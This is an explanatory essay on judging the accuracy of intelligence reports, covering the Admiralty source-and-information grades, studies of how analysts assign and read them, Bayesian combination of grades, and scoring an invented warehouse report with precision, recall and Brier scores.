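# Evaluating Intelligence Reports Whose Accuracy Cannot Easily Be Checked

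## What an intelligence report claims and why checking it is hard

An intelligence report describes matters that someone else is trying to hide, such as where a state keeps its missiles, what a rival commander intends, or who pays an armed group. An agency usually writes it for a government. An archived FBI page, *Intelligence Defined*, defines intelligence as information that people have analysed and refined so that policymakers can use it in decisions. Evaluators want to know whether a report's claims are true, but they can seldom go and look, because there is little point in collecting a report on something they could easily see for themselves.

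### From source to user

Most reports involve four parties. A source has, or claims to have, access to the facts. A collector, such as a case officer, obtains the source's information and writes it up. An analyst compares it with other material and judges what it means, and a user, such as a minister or a general, acts on the result. The user usually starts the process. Government Executive's *Producing Intelligence* (2003) describes the sequence in the United States. Officials first request a report on a topic. Agencies then gather raw material from intercepted communications, informants and published sources, and specialists decrypt it or otherwise put it into a form that analysts can use. The CIA's archived page *intelligence cycle* mentions agents and defectors who provide information the agency can't get any other way. That is a good reason to recruit them, but it also tends to mean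 that nobody can check what they say against another source.

A raw report passes on what one source said or one sensor recorded. A finished assessment combines raw reports with background knowledge to reach an often hedged judgment. Either can be wrong while the other is right. For example, if a driver falsely says he unloaded missile parts, a raw report can record his words accurately, but an analyst who believes him may reach the wrong judgment.

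The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, separated checking the reporting chain from judging the content. In the edited text published as The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), the first stage is validation, which involves checking whether everyone along the chain quoted the informant properly and whether he could have known and understood what he claims to know. It also involves checking whether he wants money or approval and whether the other side might control him. The letter-and-number grades on many reports summarize the answers to questions like these. The next stage is analysis, in which the facts in the report are examined and placed in a larger picture. The last is assessment, which is deciding what that picture supports, at the risk of picking whatever fits earlier conclusions.

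British reporting on Iraq went wrong at more than one of these points. One error arose between source and analyst. According to the text in The Independent, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service lacked direct access to the source on mobile biological laboratories. Butler found that the man's information, if correctly reported, would not have fitted the judgment that Iraq held stocks of recently made biological agent. A second error arose between analyst and reader. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's national assessments, had warned how limited some of its evidence was, but the government's public dossier of September 2002 did not include those warnings.

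### An invented report, and what its scores would mean

The following report is invented, and so are the place and the officer.

> This report of 1 March concerns a warehouse on the edge of a port town.
>
> 1. The warehouse is guarded.
> 2. Two trucks arrive nightly.
> 3. The warehouse holds missile parts.
> 4. Colonel Tarn runs it.
> 5. A shipment will probably leave within 30 days.
> 6. There is water nearby.

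A patient observer across the road could settle the claims about guards, trucks and water. Checking the claims about the missile parts and the colonel's role would require someone inside, or documents. The claim about the shipment is a forecast with a probability attached, but claims about the past and present can be uncertain too. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, count any published judgment under uncertainty as an estimate, whatever its tense. Their example is the 2007 American assessment that Iran had already halted its nuclear weapons programme.

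Suppose inspectors enter the warehouse on 1 June and seize its gate log. They find guards, a river 400 metres away, crates of irrigation pumps and a civilian manager who has never heard of Colonel Tarn. The log shows two trucks on 26 of the 30 nights after the report, and a large shipment out on 20 March. These findings are the ground truth, meaning the facts as established independently of the report being judged. If the inspectors had only telephoned the original source and asked him again, they would not have ground truth, because his answer would not be independent of the report.

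Precision is the share of a report's claims that are true. This report makes five unhedged claims, of which three are true (those about guards, trucks and water), so its precision is 60 per cent. This excludes the claim about the shipment, which needs separate treatment because it includes the word "probably".

Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the report contains. If the inspectors list eight facts that a user would have wanted, such as the contents, the owner and where the trucks came from, and the report has only two of the eight, the guards and the trucks, recall is 25 per cent. The claim about the river was true but doesn't raise recall, because nobody needed it. Recall is also the harder figure to get for a real target, since it requires a list of everything worth knowing about a place that its owner is hiding.

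A source can also look accurate while knowing nothing about the target, by padding a report with safe statements. A base rate is how often a claim of a given kind would be true by chance or for any target. If 90 of every 100 warehouses in the region stand within a kilometre of water, someone who had never heard of this one could write "there is water nearby" and be right nine times in ten. Without the river claim, the report's precision falls to two out of four.

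Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. It cannot be judged from the shipment of 20 March alone. But if the analyst says that each of twenty shipments will "probably" leave on time, and means 70 per cent, about fourteen should do so. Analysts' real forecasts can be checked the same way. David Mandel, writing in Policy Options about research with Alan Barnes, gives the example of a forecast that two countries were "very unlikely" to launch an offensive war within six months, which was assigned a probability of one in ten. If a hundred events are each given that probability, about ten should happen. However, well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a meteorologist in a region where it rains every tenth day who predicts a 10 per cent chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated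 but don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different assessors score the same report. The gate log shows two trucks arriving on 26 of 30 nights, so one assessor may mark "two trucks arrive nightly" true while another marks it false. If they match on the other five claims, they agree on five of six, or 83 per cent. A resolution rule states before scoring what evidence will make a claim count as true, false or undecided. For example, a rule that this claim is true if two trucks arrive on at least 25 of the 30 nights would have prevented the disagreement.

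### Why the truth is missing or late

Inspectors rarely find a record, such as a gate log, that settles whether a report was accurate. The target of a report hides the facts on purpose and may plant false ones. This secrecy makes the report valuable but also removes the means of checking it. Even controlling the territory may not help much. In July 2004, more than a year after the invasion of Iraq, Butler still thought it was too early to reach conclusions about the country's prohibited weapons, according to the text in The Independent, because looting might have destroyed much of the evidence and some material might be hidden in the sand. Other claims may never be checked against the facts. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that evaluators can rarely verify a judgment about a leader's preferences or state of mind.

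Agencies' own vague wording can make their reports as hard to check as secrecy does. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chances of the planned Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba at around 30 per cent, then wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, said he had expected readers to take it as "not too good". Because the phrase had no fixed meaning, no later event could show whether it was accurate. The problem is also common in more routine work. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could code only 2,013, or 56 per cent, for scoring.

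In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) asked five readers what probability was conveyed by a judgement in a 2007 American estimate on Iraq that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". The readers gave similar answers of 80, 85, 75, 85 and 70 per cent. The researchers then asked two subject experts, who had not seen the forecast or these numbers, whether the claim had turned out to be true. One rated it definitely false, and the other could not answer. The readers largely agreed on what "not likely" meant, but it was unclear what counted as a "major driver".

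Vague timing can make a forecast as hard to check as a vague adjective does. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast a forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will likely lose power "soon" with one that he will likely lose power by 31 December 2015. Assad lost power in December 2024, so an evaluator can record that the event in the second forecast did not happen, but people could argue indefinitely over whether it happened "soon".

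Long-range forecasts are also harder to check because people's memories of what they predicted shift before the outcome is known. Lehner and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political analysts misremembered their own forecasts by around 10 to 15 per cent in the direction of what had happened. An analyst who gave an event a 60 per cent chance would probably recall, after it occurred, having said 70 or more. Lehner and colleagues suspect that loose wording makes this worse, since an analyst can later remember "may occur" as "probable" or "improbable", depending on what happened. An evaluator therefore needs the original text and cannot rely on the author's account of what it meant.

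A warning can also change the event it predicts. If the navy reads that a shipment will probably leave the warehouse and posts a patrol boat outside the port, the owner may keep the crates indoors. The forecast is then recorded as wrong, although it may have been right when the analyst wrote it. Lehner and colleagues call this the paradox of warning and say evaluators can test for it. They would sort forecasts by whether they plainly affected events, possibly did, or plainly did not, and compare accuracy across the groups. They saw no sign of the effect in their own data. This is only weak evidence against it, because eight of their ten documents came from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR, whose forecasts seem less likely than a secret warning to prompt a navy to act.

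### Accuracy as a standard

Comparing what an analyst said with what happened is simple in theory but hard in practice, as Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence analysis, explained in *Evaluating the Quality of Intelligence Analysis* (2012). One difficulty, which he describes in a passage that Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, is that analysts use words such as "probably", "likely" and "may". If CIA analysts had said that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, he thinks there would be no way to tell whether the statement was accurate, because "probably" allows for the analysts being wrong. Marrin also objects that holding analysts to an absolute standard of accuracy means expecting perfection from people who work on concealed facts. The usual softer standard is a batting average, as in baseball, where the best hitters fail more often than not, but nobody knows what an agency's average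 is or what it should be.

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that Marrin's puzzle arises only when evaluators judge a single estimate. Someone who says the top card of a shuffled deck is unlikely to be an ace was not mistaken if it turns out to be one, but over many deals a bad judge of odds can still be identified. Evaluators should therefore score hundreds of estimates together. Lehner and colleagues had already done this on a smaller scale, with 144 forecast events whose outcomes their experts could judge. Of the 34 events that readers took to be 80 per cent likely, 28 happened, or 82 per cent. Of the 15 they took to be 60 per cent likely, 7 happened. Perfect calibration would give 9, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

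Scoring many judgments together makes accuracy usable as a measure of an analyst or an agency, but it does little to help someone evaluate a single report. When a single confident forecast fails, Lehner and colleagues recommend a critical review of how the analysts reached it, because calibration contributes very little to understanding one document.

The work involved is a weaker excuse for not scoring intelligence judgments. Abbot Smith, an American intelligence official, reckoned in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by assessing one judgment a day each. It would actually take about five, since the load is about 1,250 judgments a year and each person would assess 250 in a 250-day working year. Yet Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic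 intelligence*, found that nobody had made a concerted effort to measure accuracy over a large set of intelligence forecasts.

### Four questions to keep apart

A claim's usefulness is separate from its truth. Usefulness, which official forms call "value", is what the report adds to an analyst's understanding or a user's decision. The claim that there is a river near the warehouse is true but useless. The forecast of a shipment might have justified sending a patrol boat even with a one-in-three chance of being correct, if the cargo were dangerous enough.

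A third question is whether the analyst reasoned soundly. The WMD Commission, an American inquiry into the intelligence failure over Iraq, wrote in the covering letter to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that analysts had reported what they believed and had simply been wrong. Their honesty did not make the claims true, and good technique does not guarantee truth either. Friedman and Zeckhauser think it perfectly plausible that analysts with excellent technique could produce inaccurate estimates, and they object to an official American list of analytic standards that includes accuracy among the marks of good technique. If accuracy is part of the definition, no one can test whether good technique leads to accuracy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, evaluates hundreds of finished products against analytic standards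 and separately interviews senior customers. The evaluations bear on reasoning and the interviews on usefulness, so a false report could do well in both.

The last question is who deserves the credit or the blame. An analyst who wrongly infers the presence of missile parts from guards and night-time trucks has made a different mistake from one who repeats a driver's lie, even though both may write the same sentence in the finished report. Rules that require a source for each claim exist partly to let evaluators tell these cases apart. In the mobile laboratories case, an evaluator who saw only the finished assessment might have blamed the informant for a conclusion that his account, correctly reported, did not support.

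## Grading the source and the information before the truth is known

An agency has to decide how far to trust a report when it arrives, which may be months before anyone can check it, if anyone ever can. The usual tool is the Admiralty code, which grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. According to Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, the intelligence officer Ewen Montagu credited the code to John Godfrey, who directed Britain's Naval Intelligence Division around the time of the Second World War. NATO and the US Army later adopted versions of it.

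### The letters and the numbers

The letter rates source reliability, which is how far an evaluator can trust a source, given its record, access and competence. The number rates information credibility, which is how likely a particular item is to be true, given its content and other reporting. The meanings below condense the definitions that *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) takes from military doctrine.

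| Grade | Label | When an officer should use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source, and a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt, and valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Neither trustworthy nor competent, with a record of invalid information |
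| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for judging the source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed and possible, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
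| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for judging the information |

Under NATO doctrine, officers should grade a source's reliability and the information's credibility independently. An improbable story from a usually reliable source therefore gets a B5, and a known liar's report gets an E1 if independent sources confirm it.

F and 6 are easy to misread as the lowest grades. An E means that the agency has used the source and found him unreliable, whereas an F usually means that the source is new. Analysts seem to understand this. In experimental data that Icard cites, the average probabilities they assigned to F and 6 fell between those for the good grades (A to C and 1 to 3) and those for the bad ones.

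### Grading two of the warehouse claims

Suppose the hypothetical warehouse report came from a driver who makes deliveries in the port. He has given the agency ten earlier reports, all about road traffic, and nine proved right. He gets a B because he has provided valid information most of the time.

The claim that two trucks arrive nightly gets a 1 because a harbour clerk who has never met the driver has told another officer the same thing, and nothing else on file conflicts with it. The full grade is B1. If the clerk had heard about the trucks only from the driver, the claim would be unconfirmed and the grade would be B2.

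The next claim is that the warehouse holds missile parts. Nobody else has described the contents, but according to an older report, missile parts enter the country somewhere along this coast. The claim agrees with some other information, so it gets a 3, and the full grade is B3.

Without that older report, the officer would have a harder choice. The claim would meet the definition of a 4, because it would be possible but there would be no other information on the subject. But the officer could also say that there was no basis for judging it and grade it 6. NATO's 2003 wording points towards the 6, since it reserves that grade for new information that offers no comparison with the target's known behaviour (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*). Two careful officers could grade the same sentence B4 and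 B6, and a reader would probably take the B4 as a warning and the B6 as no opinion.

The inspectors eventually found irrigation pumps, but the B3 grade could still have been right, because some claims graded "possibly true" will turn out to be false.

### How officers assign the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades American officers gave to short field reports during an Army exercise. Samet (1975) writes in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that fewer than half of the reports were graded. According to Icard, 608 of the 695 grades (87 per cent) had the letter for the source and the number for the information at the same point on their scales, as in A1, B2 or C3. Of these, 518 were B2. Of the other 87 grades, 75 rated the source higher and 12 rated the information higher.

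Some correlation is to be expected even if officers follow the rule perfectly, because good sources provide true information more often than bad ones do. The high share of B2s is more worrying. If three reports in four have the same grade, the grade does little to help a reader choose between them. Irwin and Mandel (2019), two researchers on intelligence analysis, think officers choose B2 because it makes the information sound valuable without making the officer look overconfident. This explanation, which Tucker quotes in *From Unreliable Sources*, would also account for a B2 habit among officers who understand the definitions.

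A follow-up by Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with their school's own answers. Samet reports that the officers differed from the school on about 15 per cent of the letters and 49 per cent of the numbers. Giving officers a flow diagram, a series of simple questions leading to the right grade, made no difference. The school's answers were only the instructors' opinions, so the figures measure agreement rather than truth. Readers of the code rely more on the number than on the letter, even though officers had much more trouble agreeing on the number.

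### How readers interpret them

Samet gave written tasks to American Army captains who were about to finish an intelligence course, and repeated most of the tasks two weeks later. Forty-nine captains took part in both sessions. He dropped 12 because their answers were incoherent, so the results from the remaining 37 probably make the code look somewhat clearer than it is.

In one task, the captains learned that an enemy would attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and the reports otherwise differed only in their grades, for example A3 against C1. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

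In another task, the captains estimated how likely a reported attack was for each combination of grades. Their average estimate was 96 per cent for A1 and 14 per cent for E5. The information grade affected their estimates more than the source grade did. They gave 75 per cent to E1, confirmed information from an unreliable source, but only 38 per cent to A5, improbable information from a completely reliable source. Lowering the information by one grade reduced the estimate by about 15 percentage points, while lowering the source by one grade reduced it by about 7.

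The captains mostly agreed on the order of the combinations. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed much less on what the labels meant as probabilities. When Samet showed them the credibility grade alone, they put "possibly true" anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. This group would have given the driver's missile claim, graded B3, an average of 67 per cent, but an individual reader might have had a quite different figure in mind.

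Few of the captains treated the two grades as independent. When Samet told them that a report had a C for its source and asked what number it was likely to have, 27 of the 37 thought some numbers were likelier than others, and on average their favourite was 3. The other ten treated every number as equally likely, which Samet took to be what the Army manual required. That seems too strict a reading, because an officer can judge two things separately and still find that they tend to go together, just as a doctor can measure height and weight separately and find that taller patients tend to be heavier. But 24 of the captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently, which is a more direct problem for the rule.

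It's less clear that the captains were wrong to give the number more weight. The manual called the number an "accuracy" rating and defined it as the probability that the reported fact was true in light of all other available information. If that information includes the source's identity, the number already accounts for the source and a reader should ignore the letter; otherwise, the reader should combine the two. The captains did something in between, perhaps because the manual's definition conflicts with its rule of independence.

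Kelly, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel returned to these questions with 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six combinations of grades without any accompanying message. They rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each combination would be. They also rated how likely they would be to use it, which was the measure of usefulness. Later in the session they repeated all the ratings except trustworthiness, so that the researchers could check how stable their answers were.

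A better letter and a better number each raised all four ratings, by about the same amount overall. The number made more difference when the source was good. Kelly and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item had the better letter and the other had the better number. Like Samet's captains, analysts thought an E1 more likely to be accurate than an A5, but the difference was small. It didn't appear in the milder comparisons (A3 with C1, and C5 with E3), or among the public. But analysts rated the item with the better source more trustworthy in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two. The question was about the information, but the word "trustworthy" seems to have made people think about its source.

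The number therefore had less influence than it had in 1975. Kelly and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that Samet's captains judged a plausible report about an attack, while the later participants saw only the grades. Analysts read the message too, so Samet's task was closer to their work in this respect, although his sample was half the size.

Participants were more willing to use information they thought was accurate, regardless of its grades. Informativeness and trustworthiness predicted this willingness less consistently. A grade that misleads readers about accuracy will therefore probably also change which reports they use.

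The answers about stability are harder to interpret. In an earlier study of 57 analysts, Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that people gave more stable answers when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. But this result may have come from the way they scored stability. On a scale from 0 to 100, two ratings can differ by at most 10 points if they average 95, but by as much as 100 if they average 50. Grades such as A1 and E5 attract ratings near the ends of the scale, so their ratings tend to look stable anyway.

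Kelly and colleagues used a different score, and the advantage disappeared. Analysts were steadiest on moderately mismatched grades, such as A3, and least steady on matching ones. When the data from the 57 analysts were rescored, the moderate mismatches again had the smallest errors. However, the new score slightly penalizes ratings near the ends of the scale, so it may have biased the comparison in the opposite direction. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared C3 with A5 and E1, since all three tend to get middling ratings. C3 was clearly steadier than E1 but not clearly steadier than A5. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

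None of these experiments compared the grades with whether the reports were true. They show that people assign and interpret the code inconsistently, but A1 reports could still be true far more often than C3 reports. Testing that would require a large set of graded reports whose claims someone had later checked.

### Stating a probability instead

Irwin and Mandel object to both the code and how officers use it. "Usually reliable" could mean many things, and the definitions don't specify whether a man who saw the crates should get a different letter from one who only heard about them. They also don't make clear whether the source was competent to judge what he was describing. A driver who can count trucks, for example, may not recognize a missile part.

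The number scale has its own problem because it uses two tests that can conflict. A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation, while grades 3 to 5 depend on how well the claim fits what the agency already believes. Samet asked what an officer should do when several sources confirm one another about something highly improbable.

Irwin and Mandel propose replacing the fixed scales with flexible guidance and having evaluators state the probability that the information is accurate. The driver's missile claim might then get "50 per cent" rather than B3. Samet had suggested a similar single figure in 1975, for the likelihood that a report was true given all the available evidence, including the source's measured record. Among his captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

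The main advantage of a probability is that someone can later check an officer's calibration. Nobody can do that with a B3 grade, because the code doesn't define how often B3 claims should be true.

Icard doubts that numbers would solve the problem, because officers disagree about numbers too. He cites one study in which participants gave the word "probable" an average probability of 0.51, with individual answers from 0.10 to 0.99, and another in which 90 per cent of participants agreed that "probably" meant about 0.75. But these studies mostly show how people interpret words, and the wide range of answers for "probable" is a good reason for the writer to give a figure. Two officers might still give different figures for the same claim, but then everyone could see the disagreement and eventually find out who was closer.

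A better objection is that figures may not change officers' incentives. Officers who write B2 because it's safe may start writing 75 per cent for the same reason. An agency would have to score the figures against outcomes and tell officers the results before it could expect much improvement.

### Combining the two grades with Bayes' rule

Tucker's objection is that the code records two ingredients of a judgment and never combines them. In his account, credibility corresponds to the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before this report came in. Reliability corresponds to the likelihood, which is how probable it is that the source would say this if it were true. Bayes' rule combines them, but it also requires the probability that the source would say the same thing if it were false:

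P(true, given the report) = P(true) × P(report if true) ÷ [P(true) × P(report if true) + P(false) × P(report if false)]

In the missile example, suppose the analyst gave the claim a probability of 0.2 before hearing from the driver. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he would report missile parts if they were there, and a 0.2 chance that he would report them if they weren't. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The denominator adds the chance of a false report, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.32. After the driver's report, the claim's probability is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

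Of 100 similar warehouses, 20 would hold missile parts, and the driver would report them in 16 of those. He would also wrongly report them in 16 of the other 80, so 16 of his 32 reports would be true.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of the report if the claim is false, here 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, which is a probability of 0.5. A further report could change the probability again, as long as its source didn't depend on the driver.

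The result is lower than many people would guess for a source who seems to be right 80 per cent of the time, because the claim was unlikely to begin with. If the analyst had started at 0.02, the same report from the same driver would have brought her only to about 0.08. Tucker thinks some intelligence failures happened because analysts believed trusted sources without considering how unlikely their claims were, and he gives the mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq as an example. He also describes the opposite failure in 1973, when Israeli intelligence ignored human sources warning of an Egyptian attack and kept its prior belief.

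A single letter can't supply the likelihood ratio, because the ratio requires both the chance of the report if the claim is true and the chance if it is false. A source who reports missile parts at every warehouse he passes never misses real ones, but he also reports them where there are none. Both chances are 1, so the ratio is 1 and his report should not change anyone's mind. The letter is supposed to reflect both hits and false alarms, but it doesn't show how many of each there were.

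Bayes' rule also doesn't determine its inputs. The 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 above are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably choose other values. Tucker accepts this because he treats probabilities as degrees of belief, comparable to the odds at which someone would consider a bet fair. Writing the numbers down at least lets two analysts see whether they disagree about the driver or about the warehouse.

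### Why a good record on easy claims may not carry over

The driver earned his B by reporting traffic. Anyone parked near the gate can count trucks, and the driver has little reason to lie about them. To report missile parts correctly, he would have to get inside, see into the crates and recognize what he saw. He might also have a reason to lie, if he knows that the agency pays more for reports on missiles than on trucks. Nine correct traffic reports out of ten are almost no evidence that he can identify missile parts or would report them honestly.

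The difference can be large. Suppose the driver calls any long metal part a missile part. He would still report missile parts with a probability of 0.8 if they were there, but he might also report them with a probability of 0.6 if the crates held pumps. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 4 to about 1.3, and the analyst who started at a probability of 0.2 should end at 0.25, even though the driver's letter grade would still be B.

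An opponent can exploit this deliberately. Tucker describes an adversary who sends a stream of true but trivial information through a source and then adds one damaging lie. If the source has made 50 true statements about traffic and one false statement about missiles, his overall record is 98 per cent, but he was wrong on the only claim that mattered. (An AI model that does well on easy questions can look more reliable than it is for the same reason.)

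In principle, the agency should keep a separate record for each kind of claim. If reliability is defined as the frequency of true reports, the missile claim should be judged by the driver's record on claims of similar importance and difficulty. But the driver may have made no such claims before, or only two, and the agency can learn almost nothing from one correct claim out of two. Tucker concludes that track records are seldom large enough to use in this way, which is probably true of most human sources on the questions governments care about.

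He would instead have analysts trace how the information reached the source and estimate how much of it survived each step. If one person passes on half of the original information intact, and the next passes on 90 per cent of what he hears from the first, 45 per cent survives (0.5 × 0.9). An agency that graded only the second man might give him a high letter grade and miss the weak step before him. The estimates for each step are still guesses, but making them helps the officer find questions he can ask, such as who opened the crates and whether the driver was there.

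### Letting credibility lead, and keeping a short code

Icard rebuilds the code around what officers already do. His formal logic ranks possible states of the world from most to least plausible, then uses the evidence to give the message a credibility degree from 1 to 6. The source's reliability letter then adjusts that degree, so reliability is secondary to credibility. This fits Samet's results and a study Icard cites, in which 55 officers on an intelligence course rated 40 messages. Credibility accounted for 57 per cent of their judgments of quality, and relevance for 19 per cent.

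Because people tend to sort the labels into good, neutral and bad, Icard also gives a version of the logic with three levels on each scale, which makes nine kinds of message. He ranks a false message from an honest source above a true message from a dishonest one. A driver who mistook pumps for missile parts would therefore rank above one who invented the nightly trucks and happened to be right. This order is sensible for deciding which sources to keep, but less useful to someone who only wants to know about the warehouse.

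The larger weakness is that Icard treats officers' habits as a requirement for the logic. The experiments show that officers rely more on credibility, but not that this makes them right more often. Samet's captains may have given the source too little weight, and if so, the logic would repeat their mistake.

There is still a reasonable case for a short shared code. An officer can assign one in seconds, and allied services can read it without sharing a language. The captains in Samet's study agreed closely on how the grades ranked, and a busy reader often needs only that ranking. Icard adds that both scales measure things that matter, and that an officer can decline to judge either one.

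The strongest reason to keep a separate letter for the source is that agencies sometimes learn more about a source later. If the driver turns out to have been inventing his reports, the agency needs to find every judgment that relied on him. A single probability does not show that reliance, because 50 per cent could mean a good source with an unlikely story or a poor source with a likely one.

The two proposals are compatible. An agency could keep the letter, note the kind of claim it applies to, and replace the number with a probability. The entry for the missile claim would then list the driver as a B on traffic and an F on cargo, and the claim as having a 50 per cent chance of being true.

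## Scoring claims against known ground truth

Sometimes the facts become known after a report is written, as when inspectors enter a warehouse, an archive opens, or the date of a forecast passes. An evaluator can then compare the report with the facts claim by claim. This involves several choices that can greatly change the report's score, so evaluators should make them before they see the facts.

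### Turning a report into verdicts

An evaluator starts by splitting the report into single claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. "Two trucks arrive nightly at a guarded warehouse" contains two claims, and anyone who scores it as one will be stuck if the trucks are real and the guards are not. Splitting too finely is also a problem. If "the warehouse is guarded" becomes three claims, about a guard at the gate, a guard at night and a guard with a rifle, one easy observation may count three times. The evaluator therefore needs a written rule for splitting, and two people who apply it to the same report should end up with much the same list. (Software can now split long texts, though someone has to check its work too.)

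Each claim then needs a resolution rule. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, illustrate the detail this takes with a fictional passage modelled on real American reports. The passage warns of widespread violence in a country where one armed group might confront another. Their question is whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, meaning at least 100 deaths within a week and at least 10 on each side. The accompanying rule defines who counts as a member of each group and requires a major news source to confirm the event. Even so, it is unclear whether a battle on 1 January would count, because the question covers events before that date, while the rule accepts events "on or before" it and then defines "before" as ending the previous midnight.

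The next step is to remove claims that would be true of almost any target. The evaluator needs a cut-off, such as a base rate of 80 per cent, and a comparison group, because the base rate depends on the group. For example, the claim that a warehouse is near water would be true of most warehouses in a port but not of most in a desert.

Judges then decide whether each claim is correct. They should see the claim and the evidence, but not who wrote the report, what grade it carried or how confident its author was. A judge who knows that the source is trusted may interpret a claim of "two trucks" generously. At least two judges should work separately so that the evaluator can measure how often they agree. Judges also need to be able to answer "undecided", and the evaluator should report the number of those claims separately.

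We can apply this to the invented warehouse report by changing two details of the earlier story. The inspectors now arrive on 15 March, before the forecast of a shipment can be checked, and they find that Colonel Tarn does run the warehouse. As before, it holds irrigation pumps.

| Claim | Resolution rule: true if... | What the inspectors find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guarded | at least one guard is on duty | Two guards | True |
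| 2. Two trucks nightly | the log shows two trucks on five nights in six | Two trucks on 12 of 14 nights | True |
| 3. Missile parts | an engineer identifies any missile component | Irrigation pumps | False |
| 4. Colonel Tarn runs it | staff or documents show that he gives the orders | Orders with his signature | True |
| 5. Shipment within 30 days | at least ten tonnes leave by 31 March | Nothing yet | Undecided |
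| 6. Water nearby | there is water within a kilometre | A river 400 metres away | True, but trivial |

### How the denominator changes the verdict

The report's precision depends on which claims the evaluator counts.

| Claims counted | True claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decided claims only | 4 of 5 | 80 per cent |
| All claims, with undecided ones counted against the report | 4 of 6 | 67 per cent |
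| Decided claims, without the trivial one | 3 of 4 | 75 per cent |
| All claims except the trivial one, with undecided ones counted against the report | 3 of 5 | 60 per cent |

An agency that required 70 per cent would accept this report under two of these rules and reject it under the other two. Counting undecided claims against a report makes sense if its author could have padded it with statements nobody can check, but it is unfair when the claim is a forecast whose date hasn't arrived. The safest course is to publish the counts so that readers can work out any of the percentages: four true claims, one of them trivial, one false and one undecided.

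All four figures also give every claim equal weight. The missile parts were probably why anyone cared about the warehouse, and the report was wrong about them. An evaluator can give such claims more weight, but has to choose the weights before the inspection, when nobody knows whose score they will raise.

Recall is the share of the facts the user needed that the report supplied. If the user needed eight facts and the report supplied three of them (the guards, the trucks and the colonel), recall is 3/8, or 38 per cent. Precision and recall are worth reporting together because a source can easily raise one while lowering the other. A report containing only "the warehouse is guarded" would have a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 1/8. Adding five guesses to the original report, one of them a correct and needed fact, would raise recall to 4/8 but cut precision on decided claims from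 4/5 to 5/10.

### Scoring the word "probably"

When the shipment forecast falls due, marking it simply true or false would ignore the word "probably". The Brier score takes the analyst's confidence into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

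A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The evaluator scores a set of forecasts by averaging their individual scores.

If a report gives no numerical probability, the evaluator has to supply one. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, "likely" and "probable" can mean anything from 55 to 80 per cent. The score depends heavily on which probability in that range the analyst meant.

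| What "probably" meant | Score if the shipment leaves | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.675 (the midpoint) | 0.1056 | 0.4556 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the shipment leaves, the same sentence scores 0.2025 when it is read as 55 per cent and 0.04 when it is read as 80 per cent, a fivefold difference. An analyst who could choose afterwards would say she had meant 80 per cent if the shipment left and 55 per cent if it stayed, because each choice gives her the lower, better score.

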